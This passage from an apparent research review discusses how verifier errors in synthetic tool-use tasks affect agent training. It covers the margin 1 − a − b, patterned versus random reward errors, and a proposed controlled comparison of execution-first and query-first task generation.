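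Wang and colleagues' comparison of verifiers is cleaner because the tasks stayed the same and only the reward changed. Models did better when the judge also had evidence from code. For demonstrations, the clearest case is Iskander and colleagues' audit, in which training on a small filtered set of *ToolLLM* examples worked better than training on the much larger original set. Both results show that checking matters, but neither study varied whether the question or the tool calls came first. *TaskCraft*'s test with GPT-4.1 varied whether the writer saw tool output, but it measured how many tasks passed a check, not what a model learned from them.

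### How many wrong rewards training can tolerate

Execution-first generation should help reinforcement learning mainly by reducing wrong rewards, so its value depends on how much harm they do. With a and b again as the verifier's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, a correct attempt earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

1 − a − b

If the errors are random, training still favors correct attempts as long as this number is positive. When a and b are both 40%, it is 0.2, a fifth of what a perfect verifier would give. That fits the study Gupta and Joshi cite, in which random flips on 40% of questions did little harm.

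Errors that follow a pattern can reinforce a mistake even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose a generator always wrongly counts returned orders, and 5% of its tasks involve a return. Only 5% of all tasks have wrong answers, but these include every task about returns, so an agent that makes the same mistake is rewarded for it each time. No single error rate is therefore safe, and a developer needs to know how errors are spread across the skills the tasks teach.

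Zhu and Kang's experiments show harm from errors of this kind, but at very high rates. Errors affected 62% of their database examples and all of the answers in their mathematics experiment. Neither experiment shows what happens at rates such as 2% or 10%, which are closer to what audits of synthetic tasks have found and matter most for a carefully filtered task set.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares execution-first with query-first tasks while keeping the tools, teacher and budget the same. Such a test could use DIVE's materials, with one group of tasks coming from its usual loop. For the other group, Claude Sonnet 4 would write questions from the same seeds and tool descriptions, and an agent would then solve them with the same tools to supply the reference answers. GPT-OSS-120B would demonstrate how to solve the tasks in both groups, and two copies of the same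 student model would train for the same number of steps, one on each group.

An equal budget could mean equal spending on generation and filtering or equal numbers of accepted tasks. Equal spending would show whether execution-first generation produces more useful tasks for the money, while equal numbers would show whether agents learn more from the tasks themselves.

The second difference may be small for demonstrations, because most unsolvable questions drop out of both groups when the teacher fails them. The reinforcement learning half of the experiment would reveal more, because a wrong reference answer can repeatedly reward the same mistake during that training.
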